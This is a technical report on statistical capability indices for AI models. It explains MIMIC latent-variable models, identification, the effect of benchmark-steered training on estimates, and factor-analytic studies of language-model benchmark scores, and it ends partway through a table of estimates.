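# Latent capability indices built from AI benchmarks that also steer training: what MIMIC identification does not guarantee

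## Benchmarks, latent variables and capability indices

A capability index summarises an AI model's scores on many tests as a single number. Forecasters extrapolate these numbers, and companies consult them before choosing a product. Much of the statistics behind them comes from psychology, where researchers have inferred hidden abilities from test results for more than a century. One statistical model from that tradition, the MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes") model, combines the scores with the inputs that presumably produce the ability. For AI, those inputs include the computing power used in training.

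### Why people want one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes a wide range of tasks in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 open-answer questions, and a language model checks each answer against the correct one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks to carry out on a computer's command line. Each AI model tries every task three times, and an attempt succeeds only if the result passes a set of automatic tests. On both benchmarks, the score is the share of attempts that succeed. AA-Briefcase, which has 91 simulated office tasks, instead gives each model a rating like those used in chess.

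A benchmark score directly describes performance only on the benchmark's own tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Hardly anyone cares about those 500 questions themselves. People read the result as a sign of reasoning ability and expect that ability to carry over to other questions and to real use.

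A full table, with every AI model's score on every benchmark, would support inferences about underlying capability better than any single test could. In practice most of the table is empty, and two AI models that share no benchmark cannot be compared directly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers 782 AI models and 64 benchmarks but has scores for only 3,796 of the roughly 50,000 possible pairs, under 8%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller and denser collection, with scores in only about a fifth of the cells. Even a leaderboard with a single operator has gaps. On the one examined in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), only 96 of 548 configurations (each one AI model at one reasoning setting) had all twelve scores.

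Benchmarks also saturate. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best AI models and are close to the highest anyone can expect. They compared the gap between the first and fifth scores on each benchmark with the statistical noise in that gap, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 benchmarks. Saturation can be good news if the AI models have mastered the task, but the benchmark still cannot reliably rank the best ones.

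A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish between weak models. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and the far more capable GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the much later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Because each benchmark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability, a comparison across many years has to link easy benchmarks to hard ones. Models tested on both make this possible, because their results show how far apart the benchmarks are in difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

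### A shared source behind the scores

This report uses covariance and correlation throughout. Covariance measures whether two quantities move together across AI models. For each model, we subtract each quantity's average from the model's value and multiply the two differences. Covariance is the average of these products over all the models. It is positive when models that are above average on one quantity tend to be above average on the other. Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

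A regression slope is the average difference in one quantity that goes with a one-unit difference in another. For example, the slope of scores on compute is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of compute (its average squared distance from its mean).

Benchmark scores covary strongly. Among the twelve benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79, and all 66 pairs were positive, though the tests range from scientific coding to following instructions. The psychologist Charles Spearman met a similar pattern in human test results in 1904 and explained it by a common source, intelligence, that lifts or lowers all the scores together. This is the idea of a latent variable: a quantity that nobody observes and that researchers infer from its effects. Here the latent variable is general capability, written η (the Greek letter eta), and the usual equation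 for the score y on one benchmark is

y = ν + λη + ε

The constant ν sets the general level of scores on the benchmark, so it is higher for an easy test. The loading λ is how much the score rises when capability, η, rises by one unit. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, describe λ as in effect a regression slope, except that nobody has data on η. The last term, ε, is measurement error, which includes everything else that affects the score, such as luck with the particular questions or a knack for one type of task.

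The standard version of this model assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with capability and with one another. Scores on two benchmarks can then covary only through η, which is unobserved, and their observable covariance is the product of the two loadings and the variance of η.

Some disturbances to benchmark scores are systematic, so testing more AI models will not average them out. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly although the AI models under test had not changed. A shift of this kind changes ν.

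Covariances between benchmark scores can also have more than one source. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two accounts of four benchmarks. In one, two separate abilities are correlated; in the other, a single general ability affects all four benchmarks and a narrower skill affects each pair. With suitable parameter values, the two accounts imply exactly the same covariances. The shared source need not be an ability. If a coding benchmark takes its questions from a popular tutorial site, AI models trained on that site will do well by remembering solutions, and their scores will be highly stable. Covariances show that scores have something in common, but other evidence is needed to identify it.

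### Averages and factor scores

An index is a number calculated from observed scores, usually intended to approximate the latent variable, which is the unobserved quantity in the equation. People often use one word for both.

The simplest index is a plain average, but its makers can also choose unequal weights. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index divides nine evaluations into four categories worth 25% each. Within the knowledge work category, AA-Briefcase counts for 15% and a test on long PDF documents for 5%. These weights reflect a judgement about what matters and are not estimated from data.

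A factor score takes its weights from a fitted latent variable model. In the equation above, if the errors are uncorrelated, each benchmark's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance. If two benchmarks have the same loading, the one with twice the error variance gets half the weight. A cruder method weights each score by its loading and ignores the error variance; *Generalized Linear Factor Score Regression* compares this method with the plain sum.

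The Epoch Capabilities Index is similar to the factor scores, although it is not a weighted sum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* replaces the straight line of the equation with an S-shaped curve, so that scores level off near 0% and 100%, and an AI model should get 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. The unit is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The main difference between this kind of index and a MIMIC model is that the index uses only benchmark scores, without data on compute or release dates.

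The choice between an average and a factor score matters less as the number of items grows. Widaman and Revelle cite Samuel Wilks's result that, with more items, equally and unequally weighted sums of the same items come to have practically the same correlations with outside variables. They also defend the plain sum, arguing that it means the same thing in every study, whereas factor weights depend on the sample used to estimate them.

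The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks higher. In *No Second Run* (2026), a new AI model has a plain average of 81.34 on 13 widely used benchmarks, below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's 83.76. On five more specialised benchmarks, which cover long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context, the new model averages 28.70 and Qwen3.5 averages 20.54. Specialised AI models can also score low on any general index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's warning that narrow models may get low scores "despite being very capable within their domain".

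### Effects of capability and causes of it

Benchmark scores are meant to be effects of capability. Statisticians call the observed effects of a latent variable indicators. A cause is an observed input that changes the latent variable, and for AI the obvious candidates are compute, data and training choices. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, recommend a thought experiment for telling indicators and causes apart. The researcher imagines a change in the latent variable and asks whether the observed variable would change, then imagines a change in the observed variable and asks whether the latent variable would change.

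They apply it to a survey of 483 people about their health. People who come to see themselves as healthier will rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, so those two answers are indicators. A stay in hospital may well change how healthy someone feels, but feeling less healthy does not by itself put anyone in hospital, so Bollen and Bauldry treat hospital stays as a cause. The same reasoning works for AI. More compute should make an AI model more capable, while a more capable AI model does not acquire extra training compute after the fact. (Strictly, they would class compute as a covariate, because it is no part of what "capability" means. For the arguments here it is enough that it acts on capability.)

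If a latent variable has several good indicators, any one of them can be left out. But leaving out a cause that is correlated with the causes still in the model may bias their estimated effects. Bollen and Bauldry warn that no statistical test settles whether a variable is an indicator or a cause, so the analyst has to know how the thing under study works.

It is hard to say whether the amount of fine-tuning on exam-style questions should count as a cause of capability. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, after an AI model has learned from a large body of general text. Practice with exam questions may teach reasoning that carries over to new problems, in which case it is a cause of capability, as compute is. It may also teach little beyond how to take that exam. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) attributes rising multiple-choice scores partly to real improvement,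 partly to training on the benchmarks themselves, and partly to clues in the format of the questions. *Benchmark Shadows* (2026) describes how, even without leaked answers, training data skewed towards the patterns of one test can raise its score without a comparable gain elsewhere. This is a direct effect, meaning an effect on one benchmark's score that does not come through a change in capability.

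*It's All Training* (2026) faced this difficulty when comparing training data. The rival AI models' training data included the training questions that come with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so the paper also reports an average over the 21 benchmarks other than MMLU. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how much training on those questions improved scores on the other 21, or whether any improvement came from real learning or familiarity with multiple choice.

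A laboratory may also order the extra fine-tuning because a score came out low. In that case, the scores partly determine the amount of fine-tuning, which in turn affects the scores.

### Four benchmarks and one cause

A small invented example shows these problems in numbers. A large group of AI models has taken four benchmarks, each with a loading of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, and the four errors are unrelated. Widaman and Revelle use the established term "parallel tests" for such a set. The only cause is x, the logarithm of training compute, so each added unit of x multiplies compute by the same factor. The unit is one standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so x has a variance of 1.

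Raising x by one unit raises capability by 0.6 units, so the causal coefficient γ is 0.6. Everything else that affects capability, such as better data or algorithms, is unrelated to compute and adds a variance of 0.64. The variance of capability is therefore 0.6² + 0.64 = 1.

Any two benchmarks have a covariance of 1, and each has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.80, about what Zhu found on the real leaderboard. Log compute has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with every benchmark, so the regression slope of any benchmark on log compute is also 0.6. An analyst can therefore recover the true effect of compute from the scores without observing capability.

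Capability accounts for 80% of the variance of a single benchmark. Averaging all four reduces the error variance from 0.25 to 0.25/4 = 0.0625, so capability accounts for 1/1.0625, or about 94%, of the variance of the average. Because the benchmarks are equally good, a factor score weights them equally and ranks the AI models exactly as the plain average does. Real benchmarks are never so well matched. The example makes them equal so that, when a conclusion fails, the cause cannot be a bad benchmark or a poor choice of weights.

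The analyst recovers the 0.6 because, in the example, compute is unrelated to everything unmeasured that affects capability or scores. Statisticians call this assumption exogeneity. It would be reasonable if developers fixed their training plans in advance, but they use benchmark scores to decide what to train next and which version to release, a practice called steering here. A laboratory that sees a weak result on the first benchmark may use more compute for the next AI model, or fine-tune it on questions that resemble the ones the earlier model got wrong. The scores then influence the inputs that were supposed to explain them. This raises the question of what the fitted model can still tell us about how capable an AI model is and what made it so.

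## The MIMIC model and what its identification proves

A MIMIC model places capability between its causes and the benchmark scores. It consists of two equations:

y = λη + ε

η = γ'x + ζ

The equation for y is the score equation from the previous section, written for all benchmarks at once. Here y is the list of an AI model's scores, and λ is the list of loadings. Measuring every variable from its average removes the constant ν. In the equation for capability, γ'x is the sum of the causes, each multiplied by its causal coefficient (γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …). The disturbance ζ (zeta) stands for everything else that makes one AI model more capable than another, such as better algorithms.

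### The assumptions

Goldberger (1972), in *Structural Equation Methods in the Social Sciences*, makes four assumptions about these equations, each requiring certain terms to be uncorrelated. The errors ε on different benchmarks must be uncorrelated with one another and with ζ. Two coding tests that reward the same formatting habit would violate the first condition, because an AI model with that habit would do better on both than its capability warrants.

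The other two assumptions together make up exogeneity. The causes x must be uncorrelated with ζ, so developers who use more compute must not also tend to have better algorithms. And x must be uncorrelated with ε, which rules out direct effects, such as fine-tuning that helps on only one exam.

The equations are also linear, with the same coefficients for every AI model. Goldberger describes the scheme as "strictly recursive", meaning that influence runs only from causes to capability to scores. Steering adds an influence from scores back to causes, and the two equations have no term for it.

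### What the equations imply for the data

Nobody observes η, but substituting the second equation into the first removes it:

y = λγ'x + (λζ + ε)

Economists call this the reduced form. An analyst can estimate it by ordinary regression, one benchmark at a time. The regressions give the slopes of the scores on the causes, and the residuals, which are the parts of the scores that the causes do not explain. Karl Jöreskog and Arthur Goldberger (1975) based their method for estimating the MIMIC model on the restrictions it places on the slopes and on the residuals.

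The causes affect the scores only through capability, so the slope of benchmark i on cause j is the product λᵢγⱼ. A table of these slopes, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each cause, therefore has proportional rows, which means it has rank one. For example, if one more unit of log compute raises a coding score by 2 points and a mathematics score by 1, then better data that raise the mathematics score by 3 points must raise the coding score by 6.

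The residuals, λζ + ε, follow the one-factor pattern of Spearman's model. Two benchmarks' residuals covary only because both contain ζ, and their covariance, σᵢⱼ, is λᵢλⱼ times the variance of ζ. With four benchmarks, σ₁₂σ₃₄ must equal σ₁₃σ₂₄, since each product contains all four loadings once.

Goldberger calls the model "particularly intriguing" because the same loadings appear in the slopes and in the residuals. If one benchmark responds twice as strongly as another to compute, it must also respond twice as strongly to the unmeasured sources of capability.

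### From hog prices to social participation

The geneticist Sewall Wright was working with unobserved variables by the 1920s. His method, path analysis, draws causal relations as arrows in a diagram and derives the correlations they imply. Wright's 1925 study of American corn and hog prices treated the amount of hog breeding as unobserved. As Goldberger recounts, economists largely ignored this work, while psychologists developed factor analysis, in which several test scores depend on a few hidden abilities.

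The economist Arnold Zellner addressed the problem in 1970 with a model of two indicators and several causes. It had no disturbance ζ, so the causes determined the latent variable exactly. In 1971 the sociologist Robert Hauser and Goldberger gave some of the path analyses common in sociology a formal statistical basis. Goldberger then added the disturbance to Zellner's model, and his 1975 paper with Jöreskog, a statistician who worked on factor analysis, treated the general case of one latent variable. Their example was social participation, with church attendance, memberships and the number of friends seen as indicators, and income, occupation and education as causes.

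Ledolter and Abraham (1976), in *The Multiple Indicator*, extended the method to several latent variables, which creates a problem that does not arise with one. If benchmarks reflect two abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, an analyst can replace them with two suitable mixtures of both and fit the data equally well. Ledolter and Abraham chose among these versions by a mathematical convention, which gives no reason to think that the chosen pair are the abilities AI models actually have.

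### Choosing a unit

A latent variable has no natural unit. If every AI model's capability number and every causal coefficient double, every loading halves, and the variance of ζ quadruples, all the observable covariances stay the same. The analyst therefore has to choose a unit before interpreting the loadings, the causal coefficients or the variance of ζ.

Analysts usually set one benchmark's loading to 1, so one unit of capability raises the score on that benchmark by one point on average. Bollen and Bauldry list alternatives, such as setting a causal coefficient to 1 or setting the variance of either η or ζ to 1. Epoch AI sets the unit with two reference models. None of these conventions affects the ratio of two causal coefficients, so "compute matters twice as much as data" would hold for any unit of capability, provided the analyst has said what one unit of each cause is.

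### Two benchmarks and one cause

One benchmark is not enough to recover all the parameters. With its loading fixed at 1, its slopes on the causes equal γ, but its residual is ζ + ε, and no calculation can separate unexplained capability (ζ) from measurement error (ε).

Two benchmarks without a cause are also not enough to identify the model. Goldberger's example is permanent income, the long-run income that economists assume people base their spending on. Its two indicators are actual income and consumption. Their two variances and one covariance give three equations for four unknowns, the two loadings and two error variances. Adding either a third indicator or a cause would provide enough equations.

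The four-benchmark example from the previous section, with more noise, shows how. Every loading and the variance of log compute x are again 1, but now γ = 0.5, and ζ and each benchmark's error each have a variance of 0.8. Capability has a variance of 0.5² + 0.8 = 1.05, which is also the covariance of any two scores. Each score has a variance of 1.05 + 0.8 = 1.85 and a covariance of 0.5 with log compute.

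An analyst who knows only the four observable numbers (1, 0.5, 1.05 and 1.85) and sets λ₁ to 1 can work backwards from benchmarks 1 and 2 alone:

| Parameter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| γ | cov(x, y₁) / var x = 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 |
| λ₂ | cov(x, y₂) / cov(x, y₁) = 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 |
| var η | cov(y₁, y₂) / λ₂ = 1.05 / 1 | 1.05 |
| var ζ | var η − γ² var x = 1.05 − 0.25 | 0.8 |
| var ε₁ | var y₁ − var η = 1.85 − 1.05 | 0.8 |
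| var ε₂ | var y₂ − λ₂² var η = 1.85 − 1.05 | 0.8 |

Calculating λ₂ involves dividing by the covariance of compute with the first score, so compute must be related to capability. If γ were zero, compute would not help and the analyst would again have too few equations.

### Five restrictions

Benchmarks 3 and 4 were not needed for the table, so the analyst can use them to check the model. Calculating λ₂ from the benchmark covariances alone gives cov(y₂, y₃) / cov(y₁, y₃) = 1.05 / 1.05 = 1, which matches the calculation that uses compute. If the second benchmark's covariance with compute had been 0.7, the calculation that uses compute would have given 1.4, and no single loading could have satisfied both equations.

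There is a general count of such checks. With m indicators and q causes, unrestricted regressions have mq slopes and m(m + 1)/2 residual variances and covariances. The MIMIC model has to reproduce them with m loadings, m error variances, q causal coefficients and the variance of ζ, less one for the choice of unit, which makes 2m + q free parameters. The number of testable restrictions is therefore

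mq + m(m + 1)/2 − 2m − q

For four benchmarks and one cause, the count is 4 + 10 − 8 − 1 = 5. Two of the five come from the one-factor pattern in the residuals. The other three require the four slopes on compute to be proportional to the loadings that the residuals imply. For two benchmarks and one cause, the count is 2 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 0. That model has a single solution but nothing to test, so a perfect fit is not evidence for it.

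Ledolter and Abraham derive a test of all the restrictions together, which compares how well the restricted model and the unrestricted regressions fit the data. If the restrictions hold and the sample is large, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution whose mean equals the number of restrictions.

Stata's *Example 10 — MIMIC model* uses a survey of 432 people. The latent variable is perceived social status, with three self-ratings as indicators and income and occupational prestige as causes. The formula gives 6 + 6 − 6 − 2 = 4 restrictions. All the estimated loadings and causal coefficients are statistically significant, yet the test statistic is 26.65, far above the 4 expected if the model were correct.

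Stata then allows income to affect people's rating of their own income directly, and does the same for occupation. The statistic falls to 4.22 with two restrictions left, which is not statistically significant. The estimated effect of income on perceived status also falls, from 0.083 to 0.054. An analyst who checked only whether the coefficients were significant would have kept the larger estimate.

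### Reflective and formative measurement

So far we have treated benchmark scores as effects of capability, which methodologists call reflective measurement. In formative measurement, the observed variables instead make up the quantity being measured. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) gives an example of each. Answers to finance questions are reflective measures because financial literacy produces them, while household assets are formative measures because they add up to wealth.

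They also repeat four established ways to tell reflective from formative measurement. Under reflective measurement, the latent variable causes the observed ones, which are interchangeable, must correlate with one another, and have the same causes and consequences. Under formative measurement, the observed variables cause the latent one. Leaving out an observed variable changes what the total means, and the observed variables need not correlate or have the same causes and consequences.

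Benchmarks could be reflective or formative indicators, depending on what "capability" means. If capability is a general ability that underlies all the scores, the benchmarks reflect it. If it is the total amount of useful work an AI model can do, the benchmarks are formative, because coding and legal research are parts of that total and removing the coding tests changes the definition. An index whose makers choose the weights, like that of Artificial Analysis, fits the formative reading at least as well as the reflective one.

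Bollen and Bauldry object that the term "formative" covers two kinds of indicator. Causal indicators affect a latent variable that also has other sources, which the disturbance term ζ represents. Composite indicators are the components of a weighted sum, which has no ζ, and their weights are not effects. The coefficients γ in a MIMIC model are effects, so they are not index weights.

#### How much the causes contribute to measurement

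Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, argue that only effects can determine what a latent variable is. Several indicators point to one common source, whereas the same causes could combine to produce infinitely many latent variables. They conclude that once a correct set of indicators is in place, the causes contribute nothing to the measurement.

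In the two-benchmark case, a cause was needed to recover the parameters because two indicators alone do not determine the latent variable. With three or more good benchmarks, adding compute to the model does not change the meaning of η, which is still whatever the benchmarks have in common. If that is familiarity with multiple-choice exams, a MIMIC model will estimate the effect of compute on that familiarity.

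The causes can still change the estimate for an individual AI model. In the example, if the disturbances are normally distributed, the best estimate of capability from all the data is 0.8 times the model's average score plus 0.1 times its log compute. Two AI models with identical scores would get different capability estimates if one had used more compute. This makes statistical sense, because the scores are noisy and compute is informative, but it would be odd in a public ranking.

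#### A cause entered as an indicator

Treating a cause as an indicator usually makes the model fit poorly when there are several causes, because indicators have to correlate through their common source, while causes can be uncorrelated. Suppose compute and data quality are uncorrelated, each has a variance of 1, and each raises capability by 0.5 per unit. With the variance of ζ still at 0.8, capability has a variance of 1.3. A model that treats both inputs as indicators then implies a covariance between them of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.19, although their true covariance is zero.

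Bollen and Bauldry's health survey shows the same failure in real data. When they entered a doctor visit and hospital stays in two periods as indicators of perceived health, alongside the two self-ratings, the test statistic was 61.39 with five restrictions. When they entered the three events as causes instead, it was 1.66 with two restrictions. Hospital stays in the past year also correlated negatively (−0.23) with stays in the four years before, which is hard to explain if both are effects of the same variable.

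A model that mistakenly treats compute as an indicator also implies that an intervention such as buying more compute would not raise capability, just as warming a thermometer by hand does not warm the room.

### Identified, estimated, fitting, true

Identification is a property of a model and can be established before anyone collects data. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition, which is that the mapping from parameter values to probability distributions is one-to-one, so no two sets of values imply the same distribution of the data. For the MIMIC model this holds once the unit is fixed, given at least two benchmarks with uncorrelated errors and one cause with a non-zero effect. The table above is in effect a proof for the smallest case. It shows that if the equations and their assumptions are correct, the population data are consistent with only one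 value of γ.

The automatic checks in software give a weaker assurance. According to *Two Rules of Identification for Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Davis, 2009), they test only local identification, so they can detect rival solutions only near the estimate.

An estimator is consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the true value as the sample grows. In the example, an analyst who knows that all the loadings are 1 can regress the average score on log compute. The typical error in γ is then 1 divided by the square root of the number of AI models, or 0.1 with 100 models and 0.01 with 10,000. This calculation assumes the AI models are independent, but many leaderboard entries are versions of the same base model, or one model at several reasoning settings, so 500 entries contain less information than 500 independent models would. And if exogeneity fails, the estimate approaches a value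 other than the true γ as the sample grows.

A model fits well when the covariances it implies are close to those in the data. Good fit is evidence for the model's restrictions, which concern proportions among slopes and covariances, but not for the analyst's other assumptions. *Worse Than Measurement Error* (2020) shows with invented and real data that when no common factor produced the data, a common-factor model can give severely biased estimates of how psychological variables are related, even if it fits perfectly. *Constructed measures and causal inference* makes the more basic objection that the causally relevant reality behind a set of indicators generally consists of several things, not one, and that factor analysis does not adequately test whether a single latent variable is enough.

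The coefficient γ is causal if changing x would change capability by the amount γ implies. A causal coefficient of 0.5 means that training the same AI model with one more unit of log compute would raise its capability by 0.5 on average. Bollen and Bauldry state that researchers have to justify this causal reading separately from the fitted model. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, finds more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics, including causal identification, so readers can infer little from the word "identified" alone in a paper on AI capability.

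With a single cause, an analyst cannot tell from the data whether compute affects capability or capability affects compute. Suppose capability does not depend on compute, and developers give more compute to model families that are already promising. Log compute then equals about 0.476 times capability plus unrelated noise with a variance of about 0.762. If the variance of capability stays at 1.05 and the benchmarks depend on capability as before, the covariance of compute with every score is 0.476 × 1.05 = 0.5, the variance of compute is 1, and all the other observable numbers are unchanged. Both accounts satisfy all five restrictions exactly. An analyst who fits the MIMIC model will report that γ is 0.5 in either case, even though extra compute has no effect on capability in the second.

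## Latent capability models fitted to language-model benchmarks

Most researchers who look for latent capabilities in language models fit only one of the two MIMIC equations, the one that predicts scores from capability. A few also fit the other, which treats an AI model's size or training as a cause of capability. Several of their models have the MIMIC structure, but they rarely use the name because they work in psychometrics or on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size, data or compute).

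### Scores without causes

Factor analysis estimates latent variables, called factors, from the scores alone. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two early applications. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models released between June 2021 and January 2023, and interpreted their three factors as language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model, was 0.70. The factor model fitted the data poorly. Its RMSEA, which measures misfit per restriction, was 0.26, where 0 is a perfect fit and values up to 0.10 are usually acceptable. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because the sample was so small.

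Ilić and Gignac (2024) started from 3,862 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, and removed redundant models until 591 remained. They first tried to model the scores using abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get that structure to fit. A general factor behind every test (average loading 0.81) fit acceptably once they added a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Model size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

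Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 newer models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the total variance, and every loading was above 0.76. They interpret this as a sign that standard benchmarks largely repeat one another and miss basic cognitive skills, so they propose new tests adapted from neuropsychology. Accuracy on one of these, in which the AI model completes a visual pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most ten AI models, but it fits the suspicion that a factor reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test.

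Percentages from different studies are often not comparable. The 75% is a share of all the variance in the scores, including measurement error. Kearns and Zhu instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which is the part that all the fitted factors explain together. In a model with only one factor, that factor explains 100% of the common variance, whatever the data.

### One factor or several

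Analysts usually choose the number of factors by a rule. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue (the variance it captures, in units of one benchmark's variance) is larger than random data of the same shape would usually produce. Other rules keep more factors. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues (2026) that kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule (keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1) and a threshold for the total variance explained.

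In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu examined whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, measure anything that academic benchmarks do not. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then ran two different tests on the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which are economic.

The structural test found one factor. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can reach. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. The test is demanding, though, because the first factor left only 2.47 for all the others, and a second would have needed almost two-thirds of that to count.

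For the predictive test, Zhu withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The reduction in squared error was small (0.037, 95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors reduced error for linear prediction methods but increased it for methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall. Three factors also helped the linear methods predict the eight academic benchmarks, so the extra structure is not specific to the economic benchmarks.

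Both results can be right, because a second dimension may improve predictions even if it is too weak to pass the structural test. Zhu therefore recommends running both tests and reporting which one a benchmark passed. But the predictive gain need not come from a second ability. Two of the economic benchmarks belong to the same family, τ-Bench, and a shared test design would also help predict one from the other. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once.

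Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using individual answers from over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor structure, in which the answer to each question depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers better than a single general factor did. But the more flexible structures could fit well even after the researchers randomly shuffled questions among the benchmarks, so a good fit is weak evidence that the benchmark-specific factors are the abilities their labels suggest.

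The bifactor result narrows the dispute, because a general factor accounts for most of the differences among AI models and smaller factors account for some of the rest. A single score may be enough for a rough ranking, but not for studying a training method that acts mainly on one of the smaller factors.

### A general factor that may be size

Release date explained about half of the variance in Zhu's general factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the drop (−5.3 to 32.7 points) includes zero. Part of what looks like a general capability may simply be that newer models are better at everything.

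Kearns makes a stronger claim about size, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that both grow with model size, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with log size. Their correlation with each other will be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An analyst who has many tests of both abilities but no data on size will find a general factor that reflects only model size.

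To avoid this, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which log size affects five latent capabilities and these produce the scores. The data are the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. Kearns fitted the model with and without size, using both raw scores and scores put through a logit transformation, which straightens the S-shaped relation between ability and score and allows for guessing.

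When the analysis used raw scores and left out model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and was related to log size (R² = 0.474). In the full model, which included size and used transformed scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory and stood in for model size.

The thesis's figures do not support this well. The model with transformed scores but without size gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as the full model. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size did very little. Kearns also removed the effect of size from each subtask separately, which lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so much of what the subtasks have in common has some other source. A correlation with size also does not show that a factor is merely size, because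 a real capability that depends on size would correlate with it too.

Adding size improved the AIC and BIC, two measures that reward a statistical model for making the data probable and penalise it for each extra parameter. But the test statistic for overall fit worsened from 1,547 to 2,127. The full model has to reproduce 19 more covariances, between size and each subtask, with only five more coefficients, which adds 14 restrictions. If size affected the subtasks only through the five capabilities, the statistic should have risen by about 14, but it rose by 580. With thousands of AI models, even slight departures from this assumption produce large statistics, and many entries are variants of one another. Still, size probably has some direct effects on particular subtasks.

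Kearns supports the model partly with a test of its predictions. The test left each subtask out of the fit in turn, then used the AI models with the lowest 80% of scores on that subtask to predict the scores of the rest. The average squared error was 1.156 with the structured capabilities, 3.561 with size alone, and 1.473 with principal components, a related method that does not account for benchmark-specific error. The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant.

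### Regressing latent abilities on size and tuning

Hardy and colleagues go further in separating the causes. Their latent regression has two layers. The first gives the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a₀g + aₖθₖ − b)

Here g is the model's general ability, θₖ is its ability specific to benchmark k, and b is the difficulty of the question. The coefficients a₀ and aₖ act as loadings, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability. Models like this, which start from answers to individual questions, belong to item response theory.

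The second layer models each of the seven abilities (g and one for each of six benchmarks) as the sum of a slope times the logarithm of the number of parameters, an effect for the type of tuning, an effect for the contributor who submitted the model, and a remainder. This is the capability equation of a MIMIC model, with seven latent variables instead of one.

Hardy and colleagues estimated both layers together, which separates the effects of size from the loadings. A regression of raw scores on size gives only their product. The benchmarks contain too many questions to fit at once, so the researchers fitted the model repeatedly to random subsets and pooled the results.

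For each slope β they also report a reliability, β²/(β² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the slope across the repeated fits. A reliability near 1 means that the slope hardly changed. The table shows some of their estimates:

| Cause | General factor | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MuSR | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more parameters | 1.05 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Chat template | −0.22 | 0.08 | 1.82 | −1.03 | 0.29 |
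| Chat tuning | −1.05 | −0.31 | −0.84 | 0.52 | −0.92 |

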